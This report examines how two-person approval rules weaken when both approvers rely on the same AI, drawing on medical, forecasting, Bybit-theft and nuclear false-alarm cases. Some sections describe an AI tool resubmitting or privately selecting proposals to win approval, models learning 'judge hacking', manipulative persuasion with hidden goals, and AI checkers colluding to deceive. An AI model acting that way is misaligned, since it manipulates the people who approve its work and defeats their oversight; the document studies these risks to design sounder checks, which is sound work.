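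The AI also reduced shared errors. When a trainee without the AI misjudged a scan, an average of 47 of the other 83 people in the group (about 57%) misjudged it too. Among trainees with the AI, the average was 26 of 83 (about 31%). By a rough calculation, two trainees chosen at random would both have been wrong on 18% of scans without the AI and 8% with it.

The mammogram experiment would lead one to expect the opposite. One reason for the difference may be that the trainees without AI were far from independent. They had heard the same lecture and were similarly inexperienced, so the same difficult scans probably misled them. The AI was more accurate than they were and could correct some of these shared mistakes. Trainees also didn't follow it blindly, rejecting two-thirds of its wrong answers, though they rejected 23% of its right ones too.

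He and colleagues then simulated committees of three trainees who decided by majority vote. The table compares the committees' accuracy with what it would have been if their members' errors had been unrelated.

| When trainees had AI | One trainee | Committee of three | Committee if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| In training only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
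| While judging scans only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% |

Training with AI made individuals better, but their committees fell slightly further short of independence, by 6.4 percentage points compared with 5.1 for trainees who never had AI. Two approvers who both learned the job from an AI may therefore share some of its influence even if neither consults it today. Using the AI on real cases did not have this effect. In the second experiment, trainees who had the AI for the first 15 scans and then lost it were still more accurate on the next 15 than those who never had it, and their simulated committees came closer to independence.

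The result is encouraging, but AI help also changed which errors trainees made. Among those trained without AI, it greatly reduced false alarms but increased the share of cancers missed from about 21% to 29%. If a hospital required two doctors to agree before sending a patient home, a missed cancer would be a false approval, the error the rule is meant to prevent. The overall fall in shared errors could hide a rise in errors of this kind.

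The participants were also novices who could win a cash prize for accuracy, and they could see the whole scan beside the AI's estimate. An approver who reads only an AI-written summary has less to check the AI's advice against.

Studies of specialists give less direct evidence. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without AI. With it, their accuracy rose by 7.5 to 10 percentage points in every group reported. But in 12 diagnoses, a pathologist who had been right without the AI adopted its wrong answer. In *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026), AI help improved accuracy and made pathologists agree with each other more often.

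When two approvers agree more often, both may have become more accurate, or both may be copying the AI's mistakes. On a yes-or-no question, two people who are each right 70% of the time and err independently will agree on 58% of cases. If both improve to 90% and still err independently, they will agree on 82%. To distinguish improved accuracy from copied mistakes, researchers need to count the cases on which both people were wrong. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a proposal for auditing doctors who work with language models, says that, to its authors' knowledge, current reporting standards for clinical AI do not require comparing the doctor's and the model's errors on the same cases.

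### Can good advice make a pair of approvers worse?

Accurate advice makes each approver more accurate. In another of Skitka's experiments, students with an automated aid responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for students without one. The aided students did better overall even though they missed an average of 2.4 of the six events the aid failed to announce, compared with 0.2 for the unaided students.

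The balance can be different when two approvers must both consent. Suppose that without AI, each passes 20% of forged invoices, independently of the other. When an AI tool flags a forgery, each passes only 2%. When the tool misses one and recommends payment, each passes 80%, the same rate at which the inexperienced radiologists accepted wrong suggestions. The table shows the share of forgeries that would get through.

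| | One approver | Two approvers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20% | 4% |
| AI that misses 5% of forgeries | 5.9% | 3.2% |
| AI that misses 10% of forgeries | 9.8% | 6.4% |

An AI that misses 10% of forgeries would halve the error rate of a person working alone but raise the pair's error rate from 4% to 6.4%. A firm that tested its staff one at a time would conclude that the tool worked very well. In this example, the tool helps the pair only if it misses fewer than about 6% of forgeries. The tool also makes the second approver less useful. Without AI, she stops four-fifths of the forgeries that the first approver passes, but with the better of the two tools, she stops less than half.

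The example is biased against the AI because it assumes that approvers working without it make unrelated mistakes. The mistakes of the trainees in China were far from unrelated, and the AI helped their committees as well as individuals. The table also leaves out false refusals, which the AI's advice could reduce. Whether a shared AI helps a particular pair therefore depends on how accurate it is, how readily they reject its mistakes, and how many errors they shared before they had it. A firm can find out by testing the pair with and without the AI on the same kinds of cases and counting the forgeries that both people approve.

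### How much of the AI's bias people absorb

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for signs that human forecasters had begun to repeat the errors of language models. The forecasts came from Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. Spiro asked three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 568 of the site's questions that already had answers. The models' errors were closely related, with an average correlation of 0.77.

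This figure probably exaggerates how far the models share biases. Spiro measured error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors by this measure, even if they did so only because neither knew the answers. Still, the figure gives approvers little reason to assume that a second company's model offers an independent opinion.

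Spiro tested whether people had absorbed the models' errors by comparing the site's combined forecasts just before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 with those about three months later, on 179 questions that were open at the launch. The forecasts had moved slightly towards the models' answers, but they had also moved towards what eventually happened, as one would expect when more information arrives. After allowing for this, Spiro found no significant sign of the models' influence.

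People may therefore absorb less of a machine's bias than feared, but the evidence is weak. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. Nobody recorded which forecasters had used a model, and three months may have been too early for many to rely on one. Spiro also tested later models than those available at the time. The site's forecasters were far more accurate than any of the three models, so they had little reason to follow one. An office approver who thinks the AI knows more than she does has more reason to follow it.

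Spiro also compared errors by topic. Before ChatGPT's release, the forecasters and the models overestimated the chance of events on much the same topics (a correlation of 0.87). Afterwards the resemblance disappeared, though with only five topics this change could be random. Spiro attributes the earlier resemblance to the models having learned human biases from human writing.

If that is right, an approver can share an AI's error without having picked it up from the AI. Suppose the owner already believes that a well-known supplier's invoices are always safe, and the AI has learned the same assumption. If she asks the AI, it will confirm her mistake, whereas a sceptical colleague might have corrected it. Similarly, *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites evidence that growths that radiologists find hard to diagnose on mammograms are also hard for AI.

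### When each approver consults the same model privately

The approvers might use the same AI without the firm knowing. For example, a bookkeeper pastes an invoice into a chatbot, which replies that it looks genuine, and she approves it with a short explanation in her own words. The owner later uses the same chatbot in the same way. The record shows approvals from two people with different explanations, but both may depend on the same model's assessment.

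In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) tested how often separate copies of a language model make the same mistake. They used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. Each copy read a record of play and judged which of two conventions a teammate was using for hints. When the copies had evidence to go on, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong about 11% of the time. If its errors had been independent, three copies would all have been wrong in 0.15% of cases, but they were all wrong in 9%. By the paper's measure, three copies were equivalent to about 1.1 independent observers.

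A weaker OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, was wrong 32% of the time, and three copies were all wrong in 16% of cases. A single copy of the better model made only about a third as many errors, but the chance that all three copies were wrong fell by less than half. Letting Opus 5.5 reason for longer, using 13 times as much text per answer, did not make it more accurate on these cases or make its copies more independent.

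The experiment involved a game, and nobody had to decide whether to follow the answers. The copies also read the same record, whereas two approvers might ask a chatbot different questions. If the bookkeeper asks whether an invoice is forged and the owner asks whether it is safe to pay, they may get different answers, and the disagreement could alert them. But if the model fails to detect the changed account number, rewording the question probably won't help much.

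Beaumaster and Schrater also analysed human forecasters from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament. People who had received the same training were no more likely to be wrong together than people with different training. But members of the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as people from different teams. People may not have been assigned to teams at random, so something else about the members could explain this. Still, the result suggests that sharing a source during the work matters more than learning the same method. The trainees in China fit this pattern less well, since training with AI appeared to leave their committees slightly further from independence.

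The approval record will not show how the approvers reached their decisions. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026), a proposal for modelling organisations in which people work with AI, points out that a record of two people's decisions can look the same whether they made the same error privately or one copied the other. It proposes recording each person's first judgement and when they saw anyone else's. A firm could extend this to private AI use by asking approvers to note their own view before consulting a model, then save the model's answer. This relies on approvers being honest, and a ban on chatbots might only make them less willing to admit using one.

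A firm could also use its test results to detect approvers who privately consult an AI. It could run a batch of forged invoices through a popular model, then plant some that the model classified as genuine and some that it flagged as forged, choosing the two groups to be equally hard for a person to spot. If both approvers pass far more of the first group than the second, they are probably relying on that model or a very similar one, even if their written explanations suggest otherwise.

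## When the shared source is tampered with or tries to persuade

The AI mistakes considered so far have been accidents. A tool may miss a forged invoice because the forgery is good or the tool is poor, but nobody has arranged for both approvers to accept the mistake. It is worse if someone else controls what the approvers see, or if the AI itself produces whatever is most likely to get their approval.

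The calculations for honest errors are a poor guide to tampering or persuasion. In the invoice example, the 5% of bad advice that convinces everyone is an average over errors that happen by chance. That average doesn't apply to a thief who controls the AI tool, because he chooses the error. He can falsify only the recommendation on the payment he wants and leave every other one correct, so that the tool does well on tests.

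### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves used a similar method to steal about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea.

Bybit kept the money in a "cold" wallet, one held offline for safety, and at least three authorised people had to sign any transfer out of it. They prepared and reviewed transfers on a web page belonging to Safe{Wallet}, a widely used product for shared approval. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that the thieves altered this page through a Safe developer's computer. The page kept working normally except when Bybit was about to move money out of the cold wallet. The signers then saw what looked like a routine internal transfer, but the instruction they signed gave the thieves control of the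 wallet.

More signers would not have helped if they relied on the same page, because they would have seen the same routine transfer. In *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), written on the day of the theft, the security firm Trail of Bits supposed that the thieves had broken into several signers' own devices. If so, extra signers would have made more work for them. But forensic investigators later traced the attack to the developer's computer, as The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* reports, so one break-in was enough to deceive all the signers.

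Trail of Bits lists two earlier thefts in which attackers changed what people saw when they signed: $230 million from WazirX in July 2024 and $50 million from Radiant Capital that October. These thieves deliberately created the kind of shared false belief that Citibank's approvers had formed by accident.

Bybit also had an AI system that looked for suspicious withdrawals. According to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, the system did not stop the attack, probably because it did not monitor the developer's computer or changes to the web page. A transfer signed by the proper people can also look normal to software that searches for unusual patterns.

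### What a separate display could have shown

Signers of such transfers often use a hardware wallet, a small device that holds a person's signing key. Some models can show the details of an instruction on their own screen before the person signs it. Because this screen does not depend on the web page, it can reveal a difference between the instruction and what the page shows. With other models, people have to "blind-sign", or approve an instruction they can't read.

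Rivas and colleagues compared the intended instruction with the false one as a signer might have seen them on a separate display. The two differed, most importantly in the type of operation. But much of the content was unreadable code, and Bybit had made a genuine transfer using the same unusual type of operation a month earlier, so a signer could have looked at the right screen and still approved. Rivas and colleagues conclude that, in practice, the signers trusted the web page and did not check carefully.

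A separate display must therefore also be readable. A plain warning that the instruction would replace the software controlling the wallet would probably have stopped the theft, since signers wouldn't expect that from a routine transfer. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack*, which infers some details of Bybit's practices, recommends that signers recalculate the instruction's identifying code on a separate secure computer and compare it with the code on the hardware wallet. This would expose a substitution even if the signers couldn't read the rest of the instruction.

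Trail of Bits also suggests delaying transfers or restricting where the money can go. These limits would apply even if every signer had been deceived, much as the Air Force's 30-minute timer gives other crews a chance to block a launch.

Comparing codes could show only that the AI's recommendation is authentic, as with a launch order, so the bookkeeper and the owner would still have to check the payment itself.

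### Trying again until the approvers agree

An AI tool needs no thief behind it to get a bad proposal approved if it can keep trying. Suppose it can put forward *k* versions of a proposal, each with a chance *s* of convincing all the approvers, and the tries are independent. The chance that every version fails is (1 − *s*)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ

In the invoice example, about 6% of bad advice gets past both approvers. If the tool can try ten versions, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or 46%. The table uses the false approval rates calculated earlier for one, two and three approvers.

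| Versions tried | One approver | Two approvers | Three approvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 6% | 5.1% |
| 3 | 37% | 17% | 14.5% |
| 10 | 79% | 46% | 41% |
| 20 | 96% | 71% | 65% |

A tool with three tries gets past two approvers more often than a tool with one try gets past a single approver, so the extra tries cancel the benefit of the second approver.

Real tries are seldom independent. Some bad proposals have a fault that no rewording can hide, such as an order the owner knows she never placed. Suppose half of them are like this, and each version of the others has a 12% chance of success. The average for a single try is still 6%, but the chance that at least one of ten tries succeeds falls from 46% to 36%. Refusals can also help the tool improve. If the owner explains each refusal and the chance of success rises from 6% by one percentage point with each new version, the chance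 that at least one of ten tries succeeds is 67%.

A refusal must also apply to later versions of the same proposal. Otherwise the tool can keep revising and resubmitting it, and one unanimous approval in, say, ten attempts is enough. The same problem arises if the tool can take a refused payment to a different pair of approvers.

To make refusals binding, the firm would have to attach each one to the payment, identified by its supplier, account and goods, because a new version of the recommendation may share no wording with the old one. Anyone who considers the payment again should also see that somebody refused it and why.

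Banning all second attempts would block too much. In the earlier example, two approvers refused 19% of sound advice, and a second independent attempt would reduce that to under 4%. A reasonable compromise is to reopen a case only when a new fact emerges, such as the supplier confirming the account number by telephone. A better-written argument from the same tool would not count as a new fact.

### Selection that approvers never see

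Binding refusals don't help if the tool discards the weaker versions of a proposal before anyone reads them, because the approvers then see only one version and have no record of the others.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had language models argue for political positions in conversations with people in the UK, who rated their agreement before and after on a 100-point scale. At each turn, some models generated at least 12 possible replies, and a second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the average persuasive effect by 2.3 points for openly available models but only 0.6 points for leading commercial models, perhaps because the commercial models' candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

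This is much less than the formula might suggest. The formula gives the chance that at least one version would work, but a tool that selects in private must also predict which one. It could predict this better with records of what the same two approvers had accepted before.

Training can amount to selecting from many more tries. If a developer rewards a model whenever people accept its answers, the model may get better at winning acceptance as well as at being right, even if nobody intends it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) call this risk "judge hacking" in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They cite an experiment in which training AI debaters with a weaker AI as judge improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

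### How persuasive AI systems are

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders. It is a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and other institutions, released in June 2026 and since revised. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a position on UK policy, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without knowing which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

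AI systems moved people's views by about 13 points on a 100-point scale relative to the control group. Members of the public moved them by 4.7 points, and elite debaters, who included four world champions and had about eight hours of paid preparation, moved them by 8.3. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve their results.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. When the experimenters limited it to messages of human length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. The claims did not need to be true to persuade, and whether people thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were inaccurate. This is a serious problem for an approver who checks only whether a recommendation sounds well supported.

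In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, professional fundraisers increased the share of the bonus donated by 6.6 percentage points, and the AI increased it by 21.3 points.

Among people the researchers contacted again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable. This fading does little to protect a firm that releases payments the same day. Having approvers wait overnight might not help much either, since in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40% of one model's effect remained after a month.

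These experiments differ from office approval. The participants were paid volunteers who talked to strangers, and the stakes were low. The experimenters told the AI to persuade, which a firm would not normally do. Policy questions have no agreed right answer, so a change of view was not necessarily a mistake. A 13-point shift in agreement therefore can't be converted into a number of extra false approvals.

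*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested something somewhat closer to a dishonest adviser. In nine studies conducted at Google DeepMind, 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India discussed public policy, finance or health with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The model had a hidden goal, and in one condition it was also instructed to use manipulative techniques. Compared with one-sided information cards, it changed both beliefs and behaviour. But using manipulative techniques more often did not consistently make the model more successful, so a firm could not rely on software that searches recommendations for manipulative language.

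Neither project tested a two-person rule. Each participant faced the AI alone, and no experiment required several people to agree before anything happened.

### Would two people be harder to persuade?

There is a good case that two people would be harder for an AI to persuade than one. An argument tailored to the bookkeeper's worries may not persuade the owner. If the AI tells them different stories, they can find out by comparing notes. The AI also has to persuade both of them, because either one can block the action by refusing.

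The first point depends on how much persuasion relies on tailoring, which so far seems to be very little. In the 2025 experiments, giving models personal information about the people they were talking to added only 0.43 points. A survey, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), reports mixed results elsewhere. In one experiment, messages tailored to up to nine personal attributes did no better than a good generic one, but in another, messages matched to people's psychological profiles had an advantage. If a generic argument works nearly as well, an AI can give both approvers the same one and leave no inconsistency for them to find. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's advantage over human persuaders also held in nearly all of the 49 subgroups examined.

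Comparing notes could still help if the approvers noticed different problems, but what they have heard also matters. Carro and colleagues tested 507 people on unfamiliar topics in science and technology. When two AI systems argued opposite sides, the share of individual judges who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one answer and the judge could question it, accuracy did not improve. Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% for groups who heard both sides and combined their answers by a weighted vote. Two approvers with one AI recommendation have heard only one side, so the groups' improvement may not carry over to them.

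Discussion can also lead the person who is right to give in. Carro and colleagues found that in panels of similar judges, a minority with the correct answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. The pattern reversed in diverse panels. They report this alongside their results for AI judges, and people may behave differently. A two-person rule gives some protection because a dissenter can veto the action, but only if they are still willing to do so after the discussion.

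The most convincing argument for requiring two approvers is that either one can veto a payment. Suppose persuasion raises each approver's chance of passing a bad payment from 10% to 40%. If it works on each of them independently, both will pass 16% of bad payments, far fewer than the 40% that one approver would pass alone. But the pair's rate was only 1% before the persuasion, so it has grown sixteenfold, while the single approver's has grown fourfold. If persuasion instead works on both approvers in the same cases, the pair's rate could be as high as 40%, in which case the second approver would add no protection.

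An experiment could settle which of these is closer to the truth. Researchers would need cases with known answers, such as a mix of real and forged invoices, or the 100 pairs of true and false statements that Carro and colleagues wrote. They would randomly assign people to decide alone or in pairs with a veto. An AI would argue for the wrong answer in some cases and give honest advice in others. In some pairs, both members would receive the same argument, while in others each would receive one tailored to them. Everyone would first record a private view, and then half the pairs could talk before deciding.

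The main result would be how often both people approved a bad proposal, compared with how often each would have approved it separately. If individuals approved 40% of bad proposals, a joint rate near 16% would support the case for a second approver, and a rate near 40% would refute it. With 200 pairs each judging one bad proposal, a rate of 16% would have a margin of error of about five percentage points, small enough to distinguish it from 40%. The researchers should also count the sound proposals that pairs refused, since a pair could resist persuasion by refusing everything. For another group of pairs, the researchers could let the AI rewrite and resubmit refused proposals, to measure how quickly the second approver's protection weakens.

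## Giving approvers separate evidence

Two approvers who read the same recommendation, or the same altered screen, can be fooled together. The usual remedy is to give one of them evidence from a different source. The US military has long done this in nuclear warning, where a false report could start a war. It uses two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics, which it calls "dual phenomenology". Satellites detect the infrared glow of a missile's exhaust, while ground radars bounce radio waves off the missile or its warhead. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes the practice from a 2011 instruction, which newer rules may have replaced.

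The two kinds of sensor tend to make different mistakes. Solar glare and the aurora can confuse an infrared satellite. In October 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack. On 3 October 1979 a radar in Oregon mistook an incoming space object for a missile launched from a submarine, and officials convened a conference to assess the threat, according to the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*. A satellite that detects hot exhaust would be unlikely to make either radar error.

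A second satellite adds less. The 2011 instruction calls for two satellites to watch the same region, because two angles help to locate a missile and identify its type. But both satellites detect heat, so another heat source might mislead both.

If the bookkeeper and the owner both approve an invoice because the AI tool recommended it, the owner's approval adds little or no evidence that the invoice is correct. It is much like a duplicate sensor report at the warning centre. Each report travels there by a fast route and a slower backup route, and the centre's computer deletes the second copy so that it does not process one event twice.

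### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, showed a Soviet missile attack. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live display. The same picture appeared at once at the headquarters of the bomber force and at the Pentagon's command centre. Officers in all three places could have telephoned each other and agreed that an attack was under way, but this would have added no evidence because they were all looking at the same picture. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the President's emergency command aircraft took off without him.

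PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* recounts that officers reviewed the raw satellite data and checked the radars within minutes. Neither showed any sign of an attack.

On 3 June 1980, the error was in a routine message that NORAD's computer sent to the other command posts. The message normally reported "000" missiles launched, but some of the zeros changed to twos, so it reported 2 missiles and then 200. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. The sensors again showed nothing unusual, and commanders called off the alert.

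The military then added a check inside the same computer, meant to recognise the error if it happened again, the Defense Secretary told President Carter in the memo *False Missile Alert* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1980). The check did not immediately identify a similar error on 6 June. Later that month, the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered that nobody should raise readiness or move forces in response to computer-generated threat data unless direct sensor data confirmed the threat, according to a declassified record published by the National Security Archive.

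Confirmation from a second source has to arrive in time. During one false alarm, an aide woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, and told him that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, then called again to say 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute from telephoning the President when the aide reported that other warning systems had detected no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the calls to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980.

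A radar also cannot detect a distant missile until it has risen above the horizon, so the lack of a radar detection in the first minutes is only weak evidence that no missile has been launched. For short-range missiles there may be no time to wait, and regional commanders accept more false reports to get a faster warning.

Scott Sagan thinks officials drew too much comfort from these episodes. He argues that a false alarm could have been more dangerous if the Soviet Union had happened to be testing missiles at the time. The sensors would have shown real launches, and officers might have read them as confirmation. One fault is unlikely to affect two separate sensors, but a fault in one can still coincide with an unrelated event that the other detects.

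### A procedure for two approvers

A firm can apply the same idea by giving its two approvers different things to read. The bookkeeper sees the AI tool's recommendation and decides whether to follow it. The owner sees only the invoice, the firm's own order, the delivery note, and the account number the supplier gave when it first dealt with the firm. Before she learns what the tool or the bookkeeper concluded, she records whether to pay, how much, and to which account. The firm pays only if the two decisions match in every detail. If they don't, payment waits until somebody finds out why.

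The owner should write down the amount and the account instead of just "yes", because two people who are both wrong on a yes-or-no question always agree, while two who make unrelated mistakes about an amount will probably write different figures. At Citibank, a checker who had first written down how much money should leave the bank would have written about $7.8 million.

In the running example, the bookkeeper passes 14.5% of bad advice. Suppose the owner works from the originals and independently arrives at the same bad payment in 10% of those cases. They then both approve 1.45% of bad advice (0.145 × 0.10), compared with 5.95% when both read the recommendation.

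The 10% figure has to apply to the forgeries that fool the tool, though, and the owner may do much worse on those than on forgeries in general. The table shows how much this matters.

| How the owner decides | Share she passes of what the bookkeeper wrongly passed | Both pass |
|---|---|---|
| From the originals, with unrelated errors | 10% | 1.45% |
| From the originals, but the tool's hard cases are hard for her too | 30% | 4.35% |
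| From the same recommendation | 41% | 5.95% |
| By tossing a coin | 50% | 7.25% |

An owner who works separately can therefore be a fairly poor judge and still be useful. The firm would do better to show her the recommendation only if she passed more than 41% of the bad payments that reach her, which is nearly three times the bookkeeper's own rate.

The owner will probably refuse more sound payments without the tool's help. Suppose she wrongly refuses 20% of them and the bookkeeper 10%. The firm would then delay about 277 of the 990 sound recommendations in the earlier example, compared with 188 when both approvers saw the advice. Those 89 extra delays would prevent 0.45 of a bad payment, which is about 200 delays for each bad payment prevented. If each delay costs 10 for a telephone call, the change pays for itself when the average bad payment would lose the firm more than about 2,000,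 before counting the cost of the owner's extra time.

Few firms would want to do this for every invoice. They could do it for the riskiest payments, such as large ones or those to new suppliers, and for a random sample of the rest.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Several experiments have tested the effect of having people record a judgment before they see an AI's advice. In most of them, the same person then sees the advice and may change their mind.

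*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several designs meant to make people think, using 199 participants. One asked for a decision before showing the AI's suggestion, another made people wait for the suggestion, and a third showed it only on request. These designs reduced how often people followed the AI when it was wrong, compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a firm that introduces one can expect complaints and perhaps attempts to get round it.

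In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional reading first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They did not take longer, but when they disagreed with the AI, they were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. An approver who has committed to an answer may defend it, so the firm should automatically send every disagreement for review rather than leave the approver to ask.

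*From Tool to Teammate*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, reports a 2025 trial with 70 clinicians in which accuracy was similar whether clinicians saw the AI's diagnosis before or after giving their own. Those who saw the AI's diagnosis first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians with only conventional resources scored 75%. The AI scored 90% by itself, so clinicians could gain a lot from its advice and had few wrong answers to reject.

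This evidence only modestly supports deciding first as a way to make one person more accurate. If the AI is good, resisting its advice causes about as many errors as it prevents. The case for a pair is different, because the owner needs to make her mistakes on different occasions from the tool, even if she makes more of them. She also never revises her answer after seeing the advice, whereas the people in these experiments could. None of the three experiments required two people to agree before acting, so the size of the benefit to a pair is untested.

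### A second AI as the check

Because the owner's time is expensive, a firm might prefer to give the original documents to a second AI. This works only if the two models make mistakes on different cases.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 language models from about a dozen companies. On 305 multiple-choice questions, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so two models picking among them at random would have matched a third of the time.

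The best model was right on 90.5% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%. The 15 models averaged about 75%. If their errors had been unrelated, that would have been enough for a majority vote to be right about 98% of the time, so weak models don't explain the vote's lower score.

Buying the second model from a different company does not guarantee independence. When Manrique and colleagues grouped the models by how often they gave the same answers, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was grouped more closely with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro than with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the similarity between Opus and Gemini may reflect their accuracy.

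As with human approvers, a second model is less useful the more often both are wrong together, which a firm can work out from each model's error rate and how often the two disagree. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of yes-or-no test questions. If their errors were unrelated, they would disagree on 18% of the questions and both be wrong on 1%. If they disagree on only 5%, each is wrong alone on 2.5% and both are wrong on 7.5%. The second model would then catch only a quarter of the first one's mistakes.

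#### Condorcet's theorem with AI advisers

People who consult several models are relying, knowingly or not, on a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If advisers judge independently and each is right more often than not, the majority becomes more reliable as advisers are added. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) examines what the person asking would see, using theory and simulation but no new data on people or models.

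Even ideal advisers often split. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two advisers will be on each side in about 61% of cases. An approver who refuses whenever advisers split would therefore reject much sound advice. A narrow split still deserves some caution. With 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall but only 84.5% when the vote is 8 to 6.

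Unanimous advice can make an approver too confident. If three independent advisers, each right 80% of the time, give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, that answer is right 98.5% of the time. If they always agree because they share a flaw, their answer is right only 80% of the time, the same as one adviser's. The approver sees three matching answers in both cases. Sasahara and colleagues suggest comparing how often a panel splits with how often an independent panel would. Once the difficulty of the questions is taken into account, too few splits can be a sign of shared errors.

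Early evidence suggests that one second opinion might be easier to use than ten. In a 2026 study by Tsuchiya and Baba, a single dissenting AI made people less likely to conform to the rest of the panel, but wider disagreement confused them.

#### Drexler's case for AI systems that check each other

When one AI system checks another, both might make the same mistake. Two capable systems might also cooperate to deceive the people who rely on them. Eric Drexler argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that designers can readily prevent such collusion among systems that only answer questions, even if none of the systems can be trusted individually.

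He argues that collusion is easier when the colluders are few, have similar histories and goals, can communicate freely, deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others did. A designer can reverse nearly all of these conditions. Some systems can propose answers while others, trained to find faults, criticise them. The designer can also limit which systems exchange messages and give them no memory of earlier questions. A lie then fails if a single critic exposes it, and the critics have no reliable way to agree to stay silent.

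Drexler is more confident in such checks than Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom were in their oracle paper, because he would design the whole arrangement to make collusion fail rather than hope the oracles' motives happen to differ.

Drexler's argument is persuasive against deliberate collusion, but models can share ignorance without colluding. The models that Manrique and colleagues tested chose the same wrong answers without communicating. Drexler also assumes that one honest critic is enough. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the Colombian questions, but no vote could identify a correct dissenter. A critic protects the approvers only if it can point to something they can check, such as a clause in a contract or a figure in the ledger.

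If the critic has no evidence to cite, discussion between the models may not help. Zietsman (2026) cites a study by Pappu and colleagues in which teams of different models performed up to 37.6% worse than their best member, even when told which member was the expert. The models tended to seek agreement instead of deferring to the expert. This is a good reason to collect each model's answer before any of them sees another's.

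#### What different training, tasks and specifications add

Zietsman's experiments with computer code help show where a second model's independence might come from. Each experiment used five short programs with one planted error in each, and AI reviewers examined each program five times. For comparison, Zietsman also ran an executable specification, which is a set of tests that state what each program should do.

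Claude found every textbook error, such as a wrong rule for leap years, but did worse when the code broke only an industry convention. It never caught that a function for estimating interest rates between two dates used a different method from the one bond markets use. The code looked sensible, and nothing in it stated the market's convention.

Zietsman then tested four AI tools on five more errors of this kind. One program swapped the fuel reserves that international rules require for jet and piston aircraft. Only Gemini caught the swap, and it did so in all five reviews. Claude's reviews all described the swapped figures as correct. Different training data helped here, presumably because Gemini had learned the rule. But all four tools missed a violation of a medical coding rule in every review. The executable specifications caught all the errors in every experiment.

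These were small tests by one independent researcher, who knew where the errors were and wrote the specifications to catch them, so an ordinary specification would miss more. Two of the four reviewing tools also came from the same family of models. Still, the reasoning holds up well outside programming, because a reviewer who sees only the finished work can check whether it is consistent but not whether it is what somebody wanted.

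For the invoice, the firm's own purchase order is a specification, and so is a written rule that the account number must match the one the supplier last confirmed by telephone. A few lines of ordinary software can apply that rule without reading the rest of the invoice, and a persuasive recommendation doesn't affect the result.

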